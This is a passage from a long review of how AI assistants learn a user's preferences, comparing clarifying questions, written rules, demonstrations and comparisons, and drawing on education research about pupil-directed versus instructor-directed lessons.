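GPT-4 then read what each person had said and estimated the probability that she would say yes to each new case. If it estimated 0.8, it scored 0.8 if she said yes and 0.2 if she said no. From this, Li and colleagues subtracted the score GPT-4 got without any information about her. They measured this improvement at the end and also minute by minute, so that a method scored higher if it improved the predictions early. They didn't count the time people spent waiting for GPT-4.

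Questions beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 settings on the final score and in 7 of 10 on the time-based one. (Three kinds of question in three subjects make nine settings, and the paper doesn't explain the tenth.) This is weak evidence, since ten coin tosses give at least six heads 38% of the time. Yes-or-no questions beat written paragraphs in all three subjects, although the difference wasn't statistically significant for the moral question. In the article task, GPT-4's questions also significantly beat both kinds of labelling, and open-ended questions did best. Most groups had only 20 to 30 people, and the differences were smaller and noisier on another measure of accuracy.

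People found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so, especially when they could answer yes or no. Many of them gave more than a yes or no. When GPT-4 asked whether email addresses should have a length limit, one person replied that each part needed a limit of 128 characters. The success of the yes-or-no questions therefore isn't evidence that a yes or no alone is enough.

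For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they would have been with no information. This could be chance, but some people stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted one ending in .edu. People also overestimated how much they had covered. Those who described their taste in articles rated their coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards.

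GPT-4's questions could have changed people's preferences rather than uncovering them. To check, Li and colleagues compared how often people accepted each test case after answering questions and after writing a paragraph, and found similar proportions. This check would detect questions that pushed most people the same way, but not questions that pushed some people towards yes and as many others towards no.

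The people who wrote paragraphs also couldn't see any predictions until they had finished, so they couldn't spot a mistake and add a rule to fix it. Someone instructing an assistant would normally see its first draft. The experiment therefore compares questions from the learner with an unusually restricted kind of teaching, and doesn't show whether questions would still work better if the teacher could revise her instructions.

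### When telling beats showing

Even if the learner understands language, a teacher may do better to give an example. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared language with examples using pairs of people, an instructor and a pupil. The pupil had eight seconds to steer a figure around a screen and collect objects, some of which added a point while others took one away. Only the instructor could see which were which. After each of ten rounds, the instructor either sent messages or replayed the round while the pupil watched.

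The objects differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. Both methods worked for a simple rule, such as "blue is good", but messages worked better for a more complicated one, such as "solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones". Pupils who watched replays tended to settle on a rule that was simpler than the real one. If the instructor collects a solid pink triangle, the pupil can't tell which of those features, or which combination, made her choose it. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) similarly found that when neural networks taught one another, demonstrations did better on easy tasks and language on hard ones.

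Messages lost their advantage when the instructor couldn't see what the pupil saw. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, some instructors could see the value of each object but not its colour, shape or fill. They had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which didn't help much once the objects moved. Replays worked as well as before. The effect was even clearer in an earlier game with a different scoring system, which Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, ran with 164 pairs. The pupils' average final scores were:

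| | Instructor sees colours and shapes | Instructor sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Replays | 98 | 105 |

People who played without an instructor also averaged 59, so messages from instructors who saw only values didn't help. Similarly, telling an email assistant to be less formal with people the user knows well won't help if it has no record of who they are. A reply the user wrote to one of those people would at least show it how to write to that person.

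Demonstrations also shifted work from the instructor to the pupil. With the more complicated rule in the second experiment, instructors found replays easy to give but pupils found them hard to learn from, whereas the two agreed about the difficulty when the instructor used messages. This could make demonstrations more attractive for teaching an AI system, because its difficulties take up people's time only if it needs more examples. But these experiments compared results after the same number of rounds, not the same amount of time. A replay lasted eight seconds, while instructors in the earlier game could spend as long as they liked on a message.

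Most instructors in the later experiments didn't design their replays to teach. About 75% of the replays in the second experiment earned the highest possible score, so the instructors were just playing well. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues found that people demonstrate differently when asked to show a task rather than do it. In a grid where a tile's colour could signal danger, people showing the task spent more time on coloured tiles, whose safety the watcher was unsure about. They also doubled back over tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people just doing the task. A learner that didn't know the person was trying to teach it could mistake those detours for part of the task.

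### Adding a reason to a comparison

The teacher can also add words to another form of feedback. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, asked people which of two mushrooms was better and which features decided their choice. The mushrooms varied in six features, including colour, smell and weight. If a person says that only colour mattered, the learner infers that the other five features didn't, so it can swap any combination of them between the two mushrooms and assume that the person's choice would stay the same. If the mushrooms differ in all six features, this turns one answer into 2⁵ = 32 labelled comparisons, including the original.

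In simulations, the learner needed fewer comparisons when it also had descriptions and a separate preference for each feature. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, which is when the learner can make the most swaps. Peng and colleagues then tested this with 36 people, who each answered 30 questions. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and a third did both and also described what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward models.

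People who compared every feature took longer than those who only compared mushrooms, and found the task more frustrating. People who also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in either. Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions are a natural way to give feedback and add little effort. But adding a written description is unlikely to make the feature questions quicker to answer. Each group had only 12 people, so the difference between the two groups that compared features could easily reflect who happened to be in them.

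Participants in the experiment also didn't have to work out their own reasons, which is the hardest part of giving them. The researchers told people how each feature affected a mushroom's tastiness and trained them to calculate a score. The user of an email assistant has no such formula. She may say she prefers a draft because it is shorter, when she also liked its tone without noticing. A learner that treated tone as irrelevant would then generate dozens of comparisons with the wrong label.

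People's general statements about what they want can be a poor guide to what they reward. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used records of 1,396 people who had said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 language models. Their stated priorities didn't predict how much weight they gave to length, but their written feedback did. People who had asked for brevity, including in previous conversations, rewarded length less, and people who had wanted longer answers rewarded it more. A remark about a particular answer may be more reliable because the person has just seen it.

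Even so, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what people in general prefer improved them by 1.11. An assistant may therefore gain less from asking a user about her general priorities than from better training on everyone's choices. People also tend not to volunteer much. The survey behind these records asked them to write principles for an AI model to follow in every task, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that their answers averaged 40 words.

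### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers who train language models on comparisons can still let the learner choose which answers to compare. Ten drafts of the same email make 45 possible pairs, and a person has time to judge only a few. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) propose generating many answers, which takes little effort, and then choosing the most informative pairs to label.

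They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. DPO infers the reward from how training has changed the model's probabilities. If *p*₀ is the probability of an answer before training and *p* its probability now, the difference in reward between answers A and B is

λ · log [ (*p*(A) / *p*₀(A)) / (*p*(B) / *p*₀(B)) ],

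where λ is a constant that limits how far the model moves from where it started. If training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the difference is λ · log 4.

Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best one possible. The choice of pairs to compare affects both bounds through a single matrix, which measures how well the comparisons would determine the parts of the model that matter for its final behaviour. Their method chooses pairs to improve that matrix. In experiments with film reviews and with conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the model learned more from these pairs than from the same number of labelled pairs chosen in common ways.

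In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, by contrast, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from choosing pairs. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and chose new pairs as training went on, with other AI models as judges. Random pairs usually worked as well as those picked by their selection rule, and sometimes better. The exception was a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. Selection mostly prevented that but didn't make the model win more comparisons.

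The two results don't contradict each other, because the selection rules are very different. Oh and colleagues first picked the prompts to which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest difference in inferred reward, where the model already strongly favours one answer. A learner that maximised information gain would usually avoid these pairs, because it could predict the judge's choice. The experiment therefore shows only that one selection rule fails, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no others.

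They also found that selection made each round of training take about 20 times as much computing time. If a person needs half a minute to compare two answers, a developer might gladly use more computing time to save people some comparisons. The bigger problem is that this rule didn't reduce the number of comparisons. Neither study timed people, so we don't know whether the selected pairs took longer to judge.

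### Training a model to ask

GPT-4 relied on its own judgement about what to ask in Li and colleagues' experiment. Later researchers trained models to ask. An early method, STaR-GATE, had a model practise on simulated users and kept the conversations that made an ideal final response most likely. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, describe this method and develop one of their own, based on how much a question improves the final result. The value of a question is

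*V* = E[value of the best result once the answer is known] − value of the best result now,

where E averages over the possible answers. This differs from information gain. Suppose the email assistant is 90% sure that its user wants to accept an invitation. A correct reply is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing is worth 0.9 on average and asking raises that to 1, a gain of 0.1. The assistant also has no idea whether she prefers "Hi" or "Hello", but the right greeting is worth only 0.05, so asking about it gains 0.025. The greeting question yields 1 bit and the invitation question only 0.47. A learner that maximised information gain would ask about the greeting, although the other question is worth four times as much.

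Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to ask users about the images they wanted it to create. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each and turned the rest into a short request. A simulated user had the full description but only answered the model's questions. The model then wrote its own full description, and its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

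The model could ask one question for each missing detail, and a simulated user answered them all. It recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. When it couldn't ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so training improved its questions rather than its guesses. When it could decide when to stop asking, it usually asked fewer questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

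The researchers then tested the trained and untrained models with 76 people, who completed six rounds each. In every round, a person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered as many questions as she wanted, up to 15. The trained model's descriptions and images improved on the person's first request about twice as much as the untrained model's did, measured by similarity to the original. How much effort it saved depends on the measure:

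| Average per round | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 | −43% |
| Total time, in seconds | 534 | 440 | −18% |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 | +37% |

The trained model asked longer questions and got longer answers, so it saved less of the person's time than the number of questions suggests. It still produced better results in less time, which is some of the strongest evidence that a learner can be taught to use a person's time well. But the test was easier than teaching an assistant one's own preferences, because the person could look at exactly what she wanted the whole time.

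It also compared only two ways of asking questions, and no group spent the time improving their own requests. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) comes closer to that comparison, setting clarifying questions against a checklist for writing a better prompt, but it measured effort in turns and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), not minutes. The choices in the other experiments were:

| Experiment | Who chose the case | Who chose the form | Whose time, if any |
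|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, questions | GPT-4 | Researchers, but people could answer freely | People's, five minutes |
| Li and colleagues, paragraphs | The person | Researchers | People's, up to five minutes |
| Sumers and colleagues, both studies | The game set the rounds and instructors chose what to convey | Researchers | None compared |
| Peng and colleagues | A random draw | Researchers | People's, for the whole task |
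| Han and colleagues | A selection program | Researchers | None |
| Oh and colleagues | A selection program or a random draw | Researchers | Computing time |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | The person first, then the model | Researchers, but people could answer freely | People's, for each round |

Programming assistants face a similar problem, because a request for software rarely covers everything the program should do. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for choosing which questions to ask, which addresses two opposite failings in earlier methods. Coding agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. ClarifyGPT, which writes several programs and asks about the points where they behave differently, asks many unnecessary questions because programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about.

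If an agent doesn't ask about a missing detail when fixing a bug, the omission usually affects one part of an existing program, but *ICAE-Bench* (2026) points out that a missing requirement can affect the whole design when an agent builds a project from scratch. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 100 projects built from nothing. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, plays the client and answers their questions, so the test can show whether questions lead to better software but not how much of a real client's time they take.

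### Edits and complaints after the questions

An assistant can also learn from the edits people make to its answers, the complaints they write and the drafts they accept. Asking questions first can distort this evidence. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or having a smart lock installed. Each decision came with firm requirements, such as installation within a week, and left some preferences open, such as whether to install the lock oneself. Half answered two clarifying questions before getting a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away.

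Language models had generated the questions and recommendations in advance, and the researchers had checked them. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the requirements. People could accept a recommendation as it was, or select the parts they wanted changed and write a request.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also asked for fewer changes based on personal preference, probably because the recommendation already followed the preferences they had given. Not counting the time they spent answering, they took less time to read each recommendation (55 seconds against 81) and to decide what to do about it (60 against 81). But they accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among people who hadn't answered questions.

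The researchers made mistakes equally common in both groups, so this doesn't mean that clarifying questions do more harm than good. A real assistant should make fewer mistakes after asking. At these acceptance rates, it would have to make at least a quarter fewer for people to accept no more faulty answers than they would without questions. For example, if 20% of its answers were faulty without questions, people would accept a faulty answer 7.8% of the time. With questions, they would accept one just as often if 15% of its answers were faulty.

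People were most likely to miss a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was on another topic. For instance, if the assistant had asked whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, they were less likely to object that it would arrive a week too late. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make people feel the matter is settled. The recommendation also followed people's actual preference on the topic they were asked about, but a random preference on the other topic, so it may simply have suited them better. The researchers propose that an assistant should check its work most carefully on the topics it has asked about.

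An assistant that learns from edits would be misled here. Misra and colleagues' measure, the amount of editing a draft needs, would improve after a round of questions even if the drafts contained just as many mistakes. People overlooked some mistakes, but even when they later said they had noticed one, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. An assistant that treats an unedited paragraph as approved would count all the mistakes in it as things the user wanted.

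## What studies of human pupils show about control over lessons

Education researchers have for decades compared lessons directed by pupils with lessons directed by instructors. The pupil corresponds to the AI system and the instructor to the user. A pupil who picks her own practice examples resembles an email assistant that picks which draft to ask about, while an instructor who plans the whole lesson resembles a user who writes out all her rules in advance. Whether a finding applies to an AI system depends on why it held for pupils, because some things that help pupils, such as curiosity, may do nothing for a program.

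In schools, "active learning" usually means that pupils are engaged, for example by discussing problems instead of listening to a lecture. The instructor may still choose every problem, so the success of active classes is not evidence that pupils should choose. *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* (MacDonald and Frank, 2016) uses the term only for deliberate decisions about what to learn, which is close to its meaning in machine learning.

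Pupils can also control different parts of a lesson, such as the pace, the content or when to ask for help, and control over one doesn't imply control over the others. For example, a pupil may design her own experiment while the instructor decides when to offer a hint. Choosing content is the closest equivalent to a learner picking which case to ask about. Asking for a hint or a worked solution is similar to choosing the form of feedback, but the match is weaker.

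*Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012) reviews why control might help pupils learn. They can concentrate on what they don't yet know, discover things they would never see by watching, and may remember the material better. The first two reasons could apply to an AI system, but the third doesn't, because a program can store an example equally well whoever picked it.

### Pupils who pick their own examples

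Castro, Kalish and colleagues, in *Human Active Learning*, gave 33 university students a version of the threshold problem. The students saw alien eggs that ranged from spiky to smooth. Spiky eggs mostly hatched snakes and smooth ones mostly hatched birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the usual hatchling changed from snake to bird. Fourteen students picked which egg to hatch next, 13 saw eggs picked at random, and six saw eggs picked by an algorithm. Each student did five sessions of 45 eggs. In four of the sessions, between 5% and 40% of the eggs hatched the wrong animal.

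Simple halving fails when labels can be wrong, so the algorithm keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the egg at 0.5 hatches a bird, which suggests that the boundary is on the spiky side. The algorithm gives that side a probability of 90% and the other 10%. It then tests the point that splits the total probability in half, which is 0.28 instead of 0.25. If later labels contradict the first one, the algorithm raises the probability of the smooth side again.

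When few labels were wrong, students who picked their own eggs found the boundary more accurately than students who saw random ones. Their error after *n* eggs shrank roughly in proportion to e^(−λ*n*), which means that it halved every (ln 2)/λ eggs. Converting the published values of λ gives:

| Wrong labels | Eggs a student needed to halve the error | Eggs the algorithm needs, at its guaranteed rate |
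|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 17 | 4 |
| 10% | 19 | 6 |
| 20% | 23 | 13 |
| 40% | 139 | 139 |

The students' eyesight may explain part of the gap. They could barely distinguish eggs 0.06 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, and perfect halving gets that close after three or four eggs. The last row doesn't mean that the students matched the algorithm, because the guarantee covers the worst case and the algorithm often does better.

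When 40% of the labels were wrong, students who picked their own eggs did no better than those who saw random ones. This result probably doesn't carry over to machines, since an algorithm can allow for wrong labels and in theory always gains something by picking. Users also make fewer errors than that. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, people mislabelled about 4% of the car prices that a program asked them about, and at that rate even the students in the egg study gained from picking.

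The six students who saw eggs chosen by the algorithm did about as well as those who picked their own when labels were reliable, and better when they weren't. But nearly all six had noticed that the algorithm's choices were getting closer to the boundary, so they guessed that the boundary was at the latest egg. Castro and colleagues doubt that these students had learned much, and call the result inconclusive. A learner that trusts its teacher's choices could also pass a test by copying the last example.

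A student who picks her own eggs also sees different eggs from everyone else, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of better examples from the benefit of choosing. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, separated them by adding people who saw exactly the examples that someone else had picked. The examples were television antennas of different sizes and angles, and people had to learn which of two channels each antenna received. If choosing only produced better examples, the people who were given them should have done as well as the people who picked them.

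They didn't, either in the original experiment or in MacDonald and Frank's online repeat. Researchers express such differences as an effect size, *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. When a single feature determined the channel, people who designed their own antennas beat people who saw random ones by a *d* of 0.47 in the original and 0.73 in the repeat. If scores are normally distributed, a *d* of 0.73 means the average person who designed antennas scored higher than 77% of those who saw random ones.

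Choosing examples may help because it makes people pay attention. Markant and Gureckis propose another explanation, that people pick examples to test their own hunches. Someone who suspects that only size matters will compare large antennas with small ones. Those examples answer her question but are nearly useless to someone who suspects the angle. In the original experiment, choosing didn't help when the channel depended on size and angle together, a kind of rule that people seldom had in mind. Extra attention should have helped there too. MacDonald and Frank, however, found a smaller advantage for that kind of rule, so attention may account for some of the benefit.

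The two explanations have different consequences for machines. A program that trains on the same examples in the same order ends up the same whoever picked them, unless it also draws conclusions from the choice, so any benefit from attention disappears. But it still matters whether the examples fit the program's hunches. Questions that one assistant asked to settle its own doubts may do little for another with different doubts. And a user who doesn't know what her assistant suspects may pick examples that don't address its doubts.

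People also pick examples less thoroughly than a program can. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, found that people prefer examples that decide between two possibilities over ones that are uncertain across all of them. A program that calculates information gain considers every possibility at once. Experiments with pupils may therefore underestimate how much a machine gains by picking its own examples, at least when the right answer is among the possibilities it considers.

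MacDonald and Frank also tested whether the order mattered. Some people received a block of antennas and then designed their own, while others did the reverse. Those who started by receiving antennas improved more, designed more informative antennas, and spent less time on training than those who started by designing them. People who designed antennas in both blocks were slightly more accurate than the group that received them first, but took longer.

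MacDonald and Frank cite studies that favour the opposite order, with choosing before receiving. In one, people learned words better if they chose first, and in another, students who struggled with a problem got more out of the instruction that followed. MacDonald and Frank suggest that receiving first suits tasks where people are unlikely to find the answer alone, and choosing first suits tasks small enough to explore. This difference between tasks also explains why Suh and colleagues' proofs and Yang and Shafto's simulations favoured opposite orders. It doesn't depend on attention or memory, so it probably applies beyond human pupils.

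### How much guidance pupils need

In 2006, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark argued that lessons with minimal guidance don't work. They drew on cognitive load theory, which concerns the limits of working memory. A novice has no knowledge to narrow her search for a solution, so she has to try many possibilities and keep track of them, which takes up the memory she needs for learning. They argued that an instructor should first explain the idea and model the procedure, then hand over control as the pupil's knowledge grows.

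Klahr and Nigam's 2004 experiment is one of the best-known results favouring instruction over discovery. They compared ways of teaching children to run a fair experiment, which means changing only one thing at a time. Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011), in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, give an effect size of −1.14 for children who had to discover the principle themselves, which means the average child in the discovery group did worse than 87% of those who received instruction.

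The working memory part of the argument applies less to a program, which can keep more than a thousand candidate rules and weigh each against every answer, as Jeon and colleagues' simulated robot arm did. But Klahr also pointed out that the materials gave the children no sign of their mistake. A child who changes two things at once still gets a result that looks just like the result of a good experiment. An assistant that varies the length and tone of a draft together has the same problem, because it may credit the wrong feature when the user picks one of the drafts.

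Alfieri and colleagues combined 164 studies in two meta-analyses. The first compared unassisted discovery, in which pupils got no guidance or feedback, with explicit instruction. The second covered what they call enhanced discovery, in which pupils explored with support, explained their ideas, or generated rules and answers. Positive numbers favour discovery:

| Kind of discovery | Compared with | Effect size |
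|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | All explicit instruction | −0.38 |
| Unassisted | Direct teaching | −0.29 |
| Unassisted | Feedback | −0.46 |
| Unassisted | Worked examples | −0.63 |
| Enhanced, all kinds | All other instruction | 0.30 |
| Guided exploration | All other instruction | 0.50 |
| Explaining one's ideas | All other instruction | 0.36 |
| Generating rules or answers | All other instruction | −0.15 |
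| Enhanced, all kinds | Worked examples | 0.06 |

These effect sizes are less certain than they look. Selective publication may have exaggerated the effect of unassisted discovery, which was −0.67 in leading journals, −0.24 in other journals and close to zero in unpublished work. The figure of 0.50 for guided exploration includes comparisons with pupils who got no guidance, so part of it measures the benefit of getting help. Cognitive load theory also predicts that unassisted discovery will hurt young children most, but in these studies it hurt adolescents most.

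Pupils who explored with guidance did no better than pupils who studied worked examples, in which the instructor shows a complete solution. The difference of 0.06 was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence therefore best supports lessons that either give the pupil a full solution or help her while she looks for one. The guided lessons usually built in regular feedback or other support, so they don't show how well pupils do when they must realise for themselves that they need help.

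The argument resumed in 2022, when Zhang, Kirschner, Cobern and Sweller accused science-education policymakers of ignoring controlled experiments that favoured direct instruction. de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues (2023) replied with a series of reviews in *Let's talk evidence*. In one, 55% of 42 controlled comparisons favoured the lesson with more inquiry, in which pupils investigate for themselves, and only one comparison favoured the lesson with less. In a meta-analysis of 72 studies, guidance raised the benefit of inquiry by half a standard deviation, and six kinds of guidance worked about equally well. Another meta-analysis, also of 72 studies, covered Klahr and Nigam's subject, the fair experiment. Lessons that stated the rule had an effect of 0.58 and those that didn't had an effect of 0.65, which is no real difference. One review of 328 studies did favour direct instruction, but it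 didn't record what kind of lesson direct instruction replaced.

Sweller, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Response to De Jong et al.'s (2023) paper*, accept those results but object that the reviews mix controlled experiments with evaluations of whole teaching programmes. A new programme may bring new software, extra training for instructors and visits from researchers, any of which could raise scores. This is a good objection, but it applies less to two studies that de Jong and colleagues describe, in which researchers carefully designed both kinds of lesson. One covered physics lessons for more than 100 pupils each summer for five years, and the other compared direct, inquiry and mixed lessons in American and Swedish classrooms. Neither found a difference in what pupils knew afterwards.

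The two camps agree more than their tone suggests. Both reject unassisted discovery and want instruction and independent work in the same course, but they still disagree about whether a novice should always get the explanation first. De Jong, Lazonder and colleagues (2024) repeat in their next reply, *Beyond inquiry or direct instruction*, that good teaching mixes strategies according to the circumstances. In *Why not have the best of both worlds?*, de Jong, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) use principles from direct instruction to design inquiry lessons. Wilson, Therrien and colleagues (2025) add to the positive results in *Inquiry-based Science Instruction for Students with Disabilities*, reporting an effect of 0.79 in group studies, though the plausible range is 0.41 to 1.17.

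It is hard to say whether an email assistant counts as a novice. A language model was trained on far more emails than its user has read, but on the first day it has no information about her colleagues or her tastes. Sweller and colleagues find that explanation helps pupils less as they gain expertise, and may even hinder them. If something similar holds for machines, the user shouldn't spend time explaining how to decline an invitation politely, but she should tell the assistant that her manager hates long emails. The right amount of guidance would then vary between parts of the task, even for the same learner.

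### Whose time a lesson uses

Sweller and colleagues also argue that people can get information from others in a fraction of the time it takes to work it out. This is a strong argument in schools, where the scarce time is mostly the pupils'. If 25 pupils each take three hours to discover something an instructor could explain in one, and they end up knowing it equally well, discovery has wasted 50 hours of their time. An AI system can spend those hours overnight at little cost, and only the teacher's time matters.

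An assistant that learns by discovery may have to get its results from its user, so discovery is not the obvious choice for machines. A pupil testing how temperature affects boiling water can observe the result in the water, but an assistant testing whether its user likes bullet points needs her to react to them. If she spends 20 seconds on each of 100 drafts, the assistant has used 33 minutes of her time to learn something she might have written down in one minute. Discovery saves her time only where the evidence already exists, for example in the emails she sent last year.

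Alfieri and colleagues found that feedback helps, but doubt that an instructor can give every pupil in a class well-timed, individual feedback. This is more practical for a user with one assistant, who can correct a draft as soon as she sees it. But she can't be as patient as schools expect instructors to be, because she loses time while her assistant struggles, whereas ten minutes of struggle may help a pupil learn.

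### Lessons that end exploration too early

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) also found that teaching can limit children's exploration. They gave young children a toy with several functions. Children who were deliberately taught one function by an adult explored the toy less and discovered fewer of its other functions than children who received no lesson. The researchers describe a trade-off in which teaching narrows the possibilities children consider, so they learn the lesson quickly but are less likely to discover anything outside it.

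The children's reasoning was sensible. An adult who knew the toy and wanted to help would presumably have shown them its other functions if it had any. A machine that treats its teacher's choices as evidence can make the same inference without any loss of interest. If the user states one rule, about apologies, the assistant may conclude that she has no other strong preferences.

Taking a teacher's silence as a sign that there is nothing more to teach is riskier when lessons are incomplete. Many of the people who led the whole lesson in Suh and colleagues' experiment stopped too soon, so a learner that made this inference would often have been wrong. A learner can avoid the mistake by trusting the rule the teacher gives and assuming nothing about what she left out, but it then loses some of the speed that makes teaching attractive. An engineer can switch the inference off in a machine, which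 a child can't easily do.

### Learning someone else's household habits

When a user teaches an assistant to answer her email, the right answer depends on her, unlike in a science lesson, where the boiling point of water is the same whoever teaches it. In *Task Matters*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to teaching an assistant. They formed 14 pairs, each with an instructor who was familiar with two household tasks and a pupil who wasn't. The pupil had to organise a refrigerator and then mix cocktails according to the instructor's habits and preferences, which the pupil could find out only by asking.

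The researchers sorted each question by the knowledge it sought, the thinking needed to answer it and its phrasing. This gave 616 possible types of question, of which pupils used 21 for the refrigerator task and 30 for the cocktail task. The small share is less surprising given that many of the unused types would make little sense in a kitchen. Pupils asked mainly about where things should go in the refrigerator task, and about quantities, ingredients and steps in the cocktail task.

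The order of the questions changed too. With the refrigerator, nine of the 14 pupils opened with a question about preferences and then turned mainly to other matters. With the cocktails, only two did so, while ten mixed questions about preferences and procedure throughout. This makes sense because a person can describe how she likes her shelves before anyone touches them, but may not think about how much ice she wants until the glass is in front of her. The difference comes from the tasks rather than from anything peculiar to human memory, so a robot might do well to copy it. However, the evidence is thin because only 14 people asked questions, and all of them did the refrigerator first.

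Two of the 14 pupils in each task never asked about preferences, despite instructions to follow the other person's. They asked instead where the milk went or how much juice to pour. The pairs decided when a task was finished, and Hu and colleagues analysed the questions but did not score how closely the results matched what the instructors wanted. Their analysis therefore would not distinguish a pupil who arranged a refrigerator to the instructor's taste from one who did not.

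## What the learner does not know to ask, and questions that mislead

The pupils who asked only where the milk went, or how much juice to pour, at least knew that the other person had preferences. An AI system may be unable to represent the preference it should ask about. It can ask only about what it is unsure of, and it can't be unsure of something its model leaves out. Its questions also influence the answers, because people respond to whatever it shows them. For alignment, this is the most serious objection to letting the learner choose.

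### Missing features

Many robots in earlier experiments score a behaviour by adding up features, such as the arm's distance from a person, each multiplied by a weight. The designer supplies the features, and the robot learns the weights from feedback. If the designer forgets a feature, the robot can't learn a weight for it.

Suppose the email assistant's only feature is length, and it wants to know whether its user prefers short replies or long ones. She prefers long ones. But she cares much more that replies to clients don't mention when she will be away from home, and the assistant has no feature for that. The teaching then goes wrong step by step:

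1. The assistant shows her a long draft that mentions her trip and a short one that doesn't. She picks the short one.
2. Length is the only difference the assistant can represent, so it takes her choice as evidence that she likes short replies. If it assumes that she picks the draft she prefers 90% of the time, its belief that she prefers short replies rises from 50% to 90%.
3. Long drafts have more room for travel plans, so the next pair is similar. After her second answer, the belief is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 99%.
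4. Two drafts of equal length, only one of which mentions the trip, would isolate what she cares about. But whether she likes short replies or long ones, the assistant expects her to pick either draft half the time. The information gain is zero, so it doesn't ask.

The same rule sensibly stops the assistant from asking about two drafts that differ only by a comma. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that a robot of this kind infers which of its hypotheses is right without checking whether any of them is.

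Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated 500 users teaching a robot arm. Each user had a randomly chosen reward function based on the arm's height above a table, its distance from a bowl and its distance from a ball. Each user gave one demonstration, then answered ten comparisons. DemPref, a method that always takes demonstrations before comparisons, learned well when it had all three features. When the researchers removed one feature (averaging the results over all three choices), DemPref's regret rose as users answered more comparisons. The users answered sensibly, but the robot attributed their answers to the two features it still had.

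Mehta and Losey's own method trains neural networks to score the robot's movements directly, without preset features. The robot improved as it got more answers, and it improved faster when it picked comparisons by information gain than when it picked them at random. It did better than DemPref with two features but worse than DemPref with three. So a learner can still benefit from choosing its questions if its model is flexible enough, though it learns more slowly than one whose designer listed the right features. Even a flexible model can learn only about what its inputs contain. An assistant that reads every word of a draft could find out that travel plans matter, but not that the user has quarrelled with a client and never put it in writing.

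Changing the form of feedback doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a second simulation, users taught mainly by correcting the arm's movements. A robot that represented only its distance from the goal interpreted every push as feedback about that distance. The email assistant could misread an edit in the same way, because deleting the sentence about the user's trip also shortens the draft.

Bobu and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Most methods fix β, which measures how reliably the teacher picks the best option, but their robot estimates it along with the reward function. Suppose a person keeps pushing the arm down towards the table, and the robot has no feature for height. None of its hypotheses explains the pushes well, so its estimate of β falls and it learns less from them. The remedy fails if a wrong hypothesis happens to fit. As long as the long drafts are the ones that mention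 the trip, the user appears to reliably prefer short replies. They acknowledge this limit and expect it to matter more as models become more expressive, because a richer model can fit almost any small set of answers.

The user could also write "don't tell clients when I'm away". A language model can understand that sentence without a feature for travel. It could also have raised the subject itself, but it might not have. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can recognise an ambiguous request when told to check for ambiguity, yet rarely ask for clarification when simply given the request. Retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the request was ambiguous. An assistant that looks through old emails before writing a draft may therefore ask less than it should.

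### What people leave out

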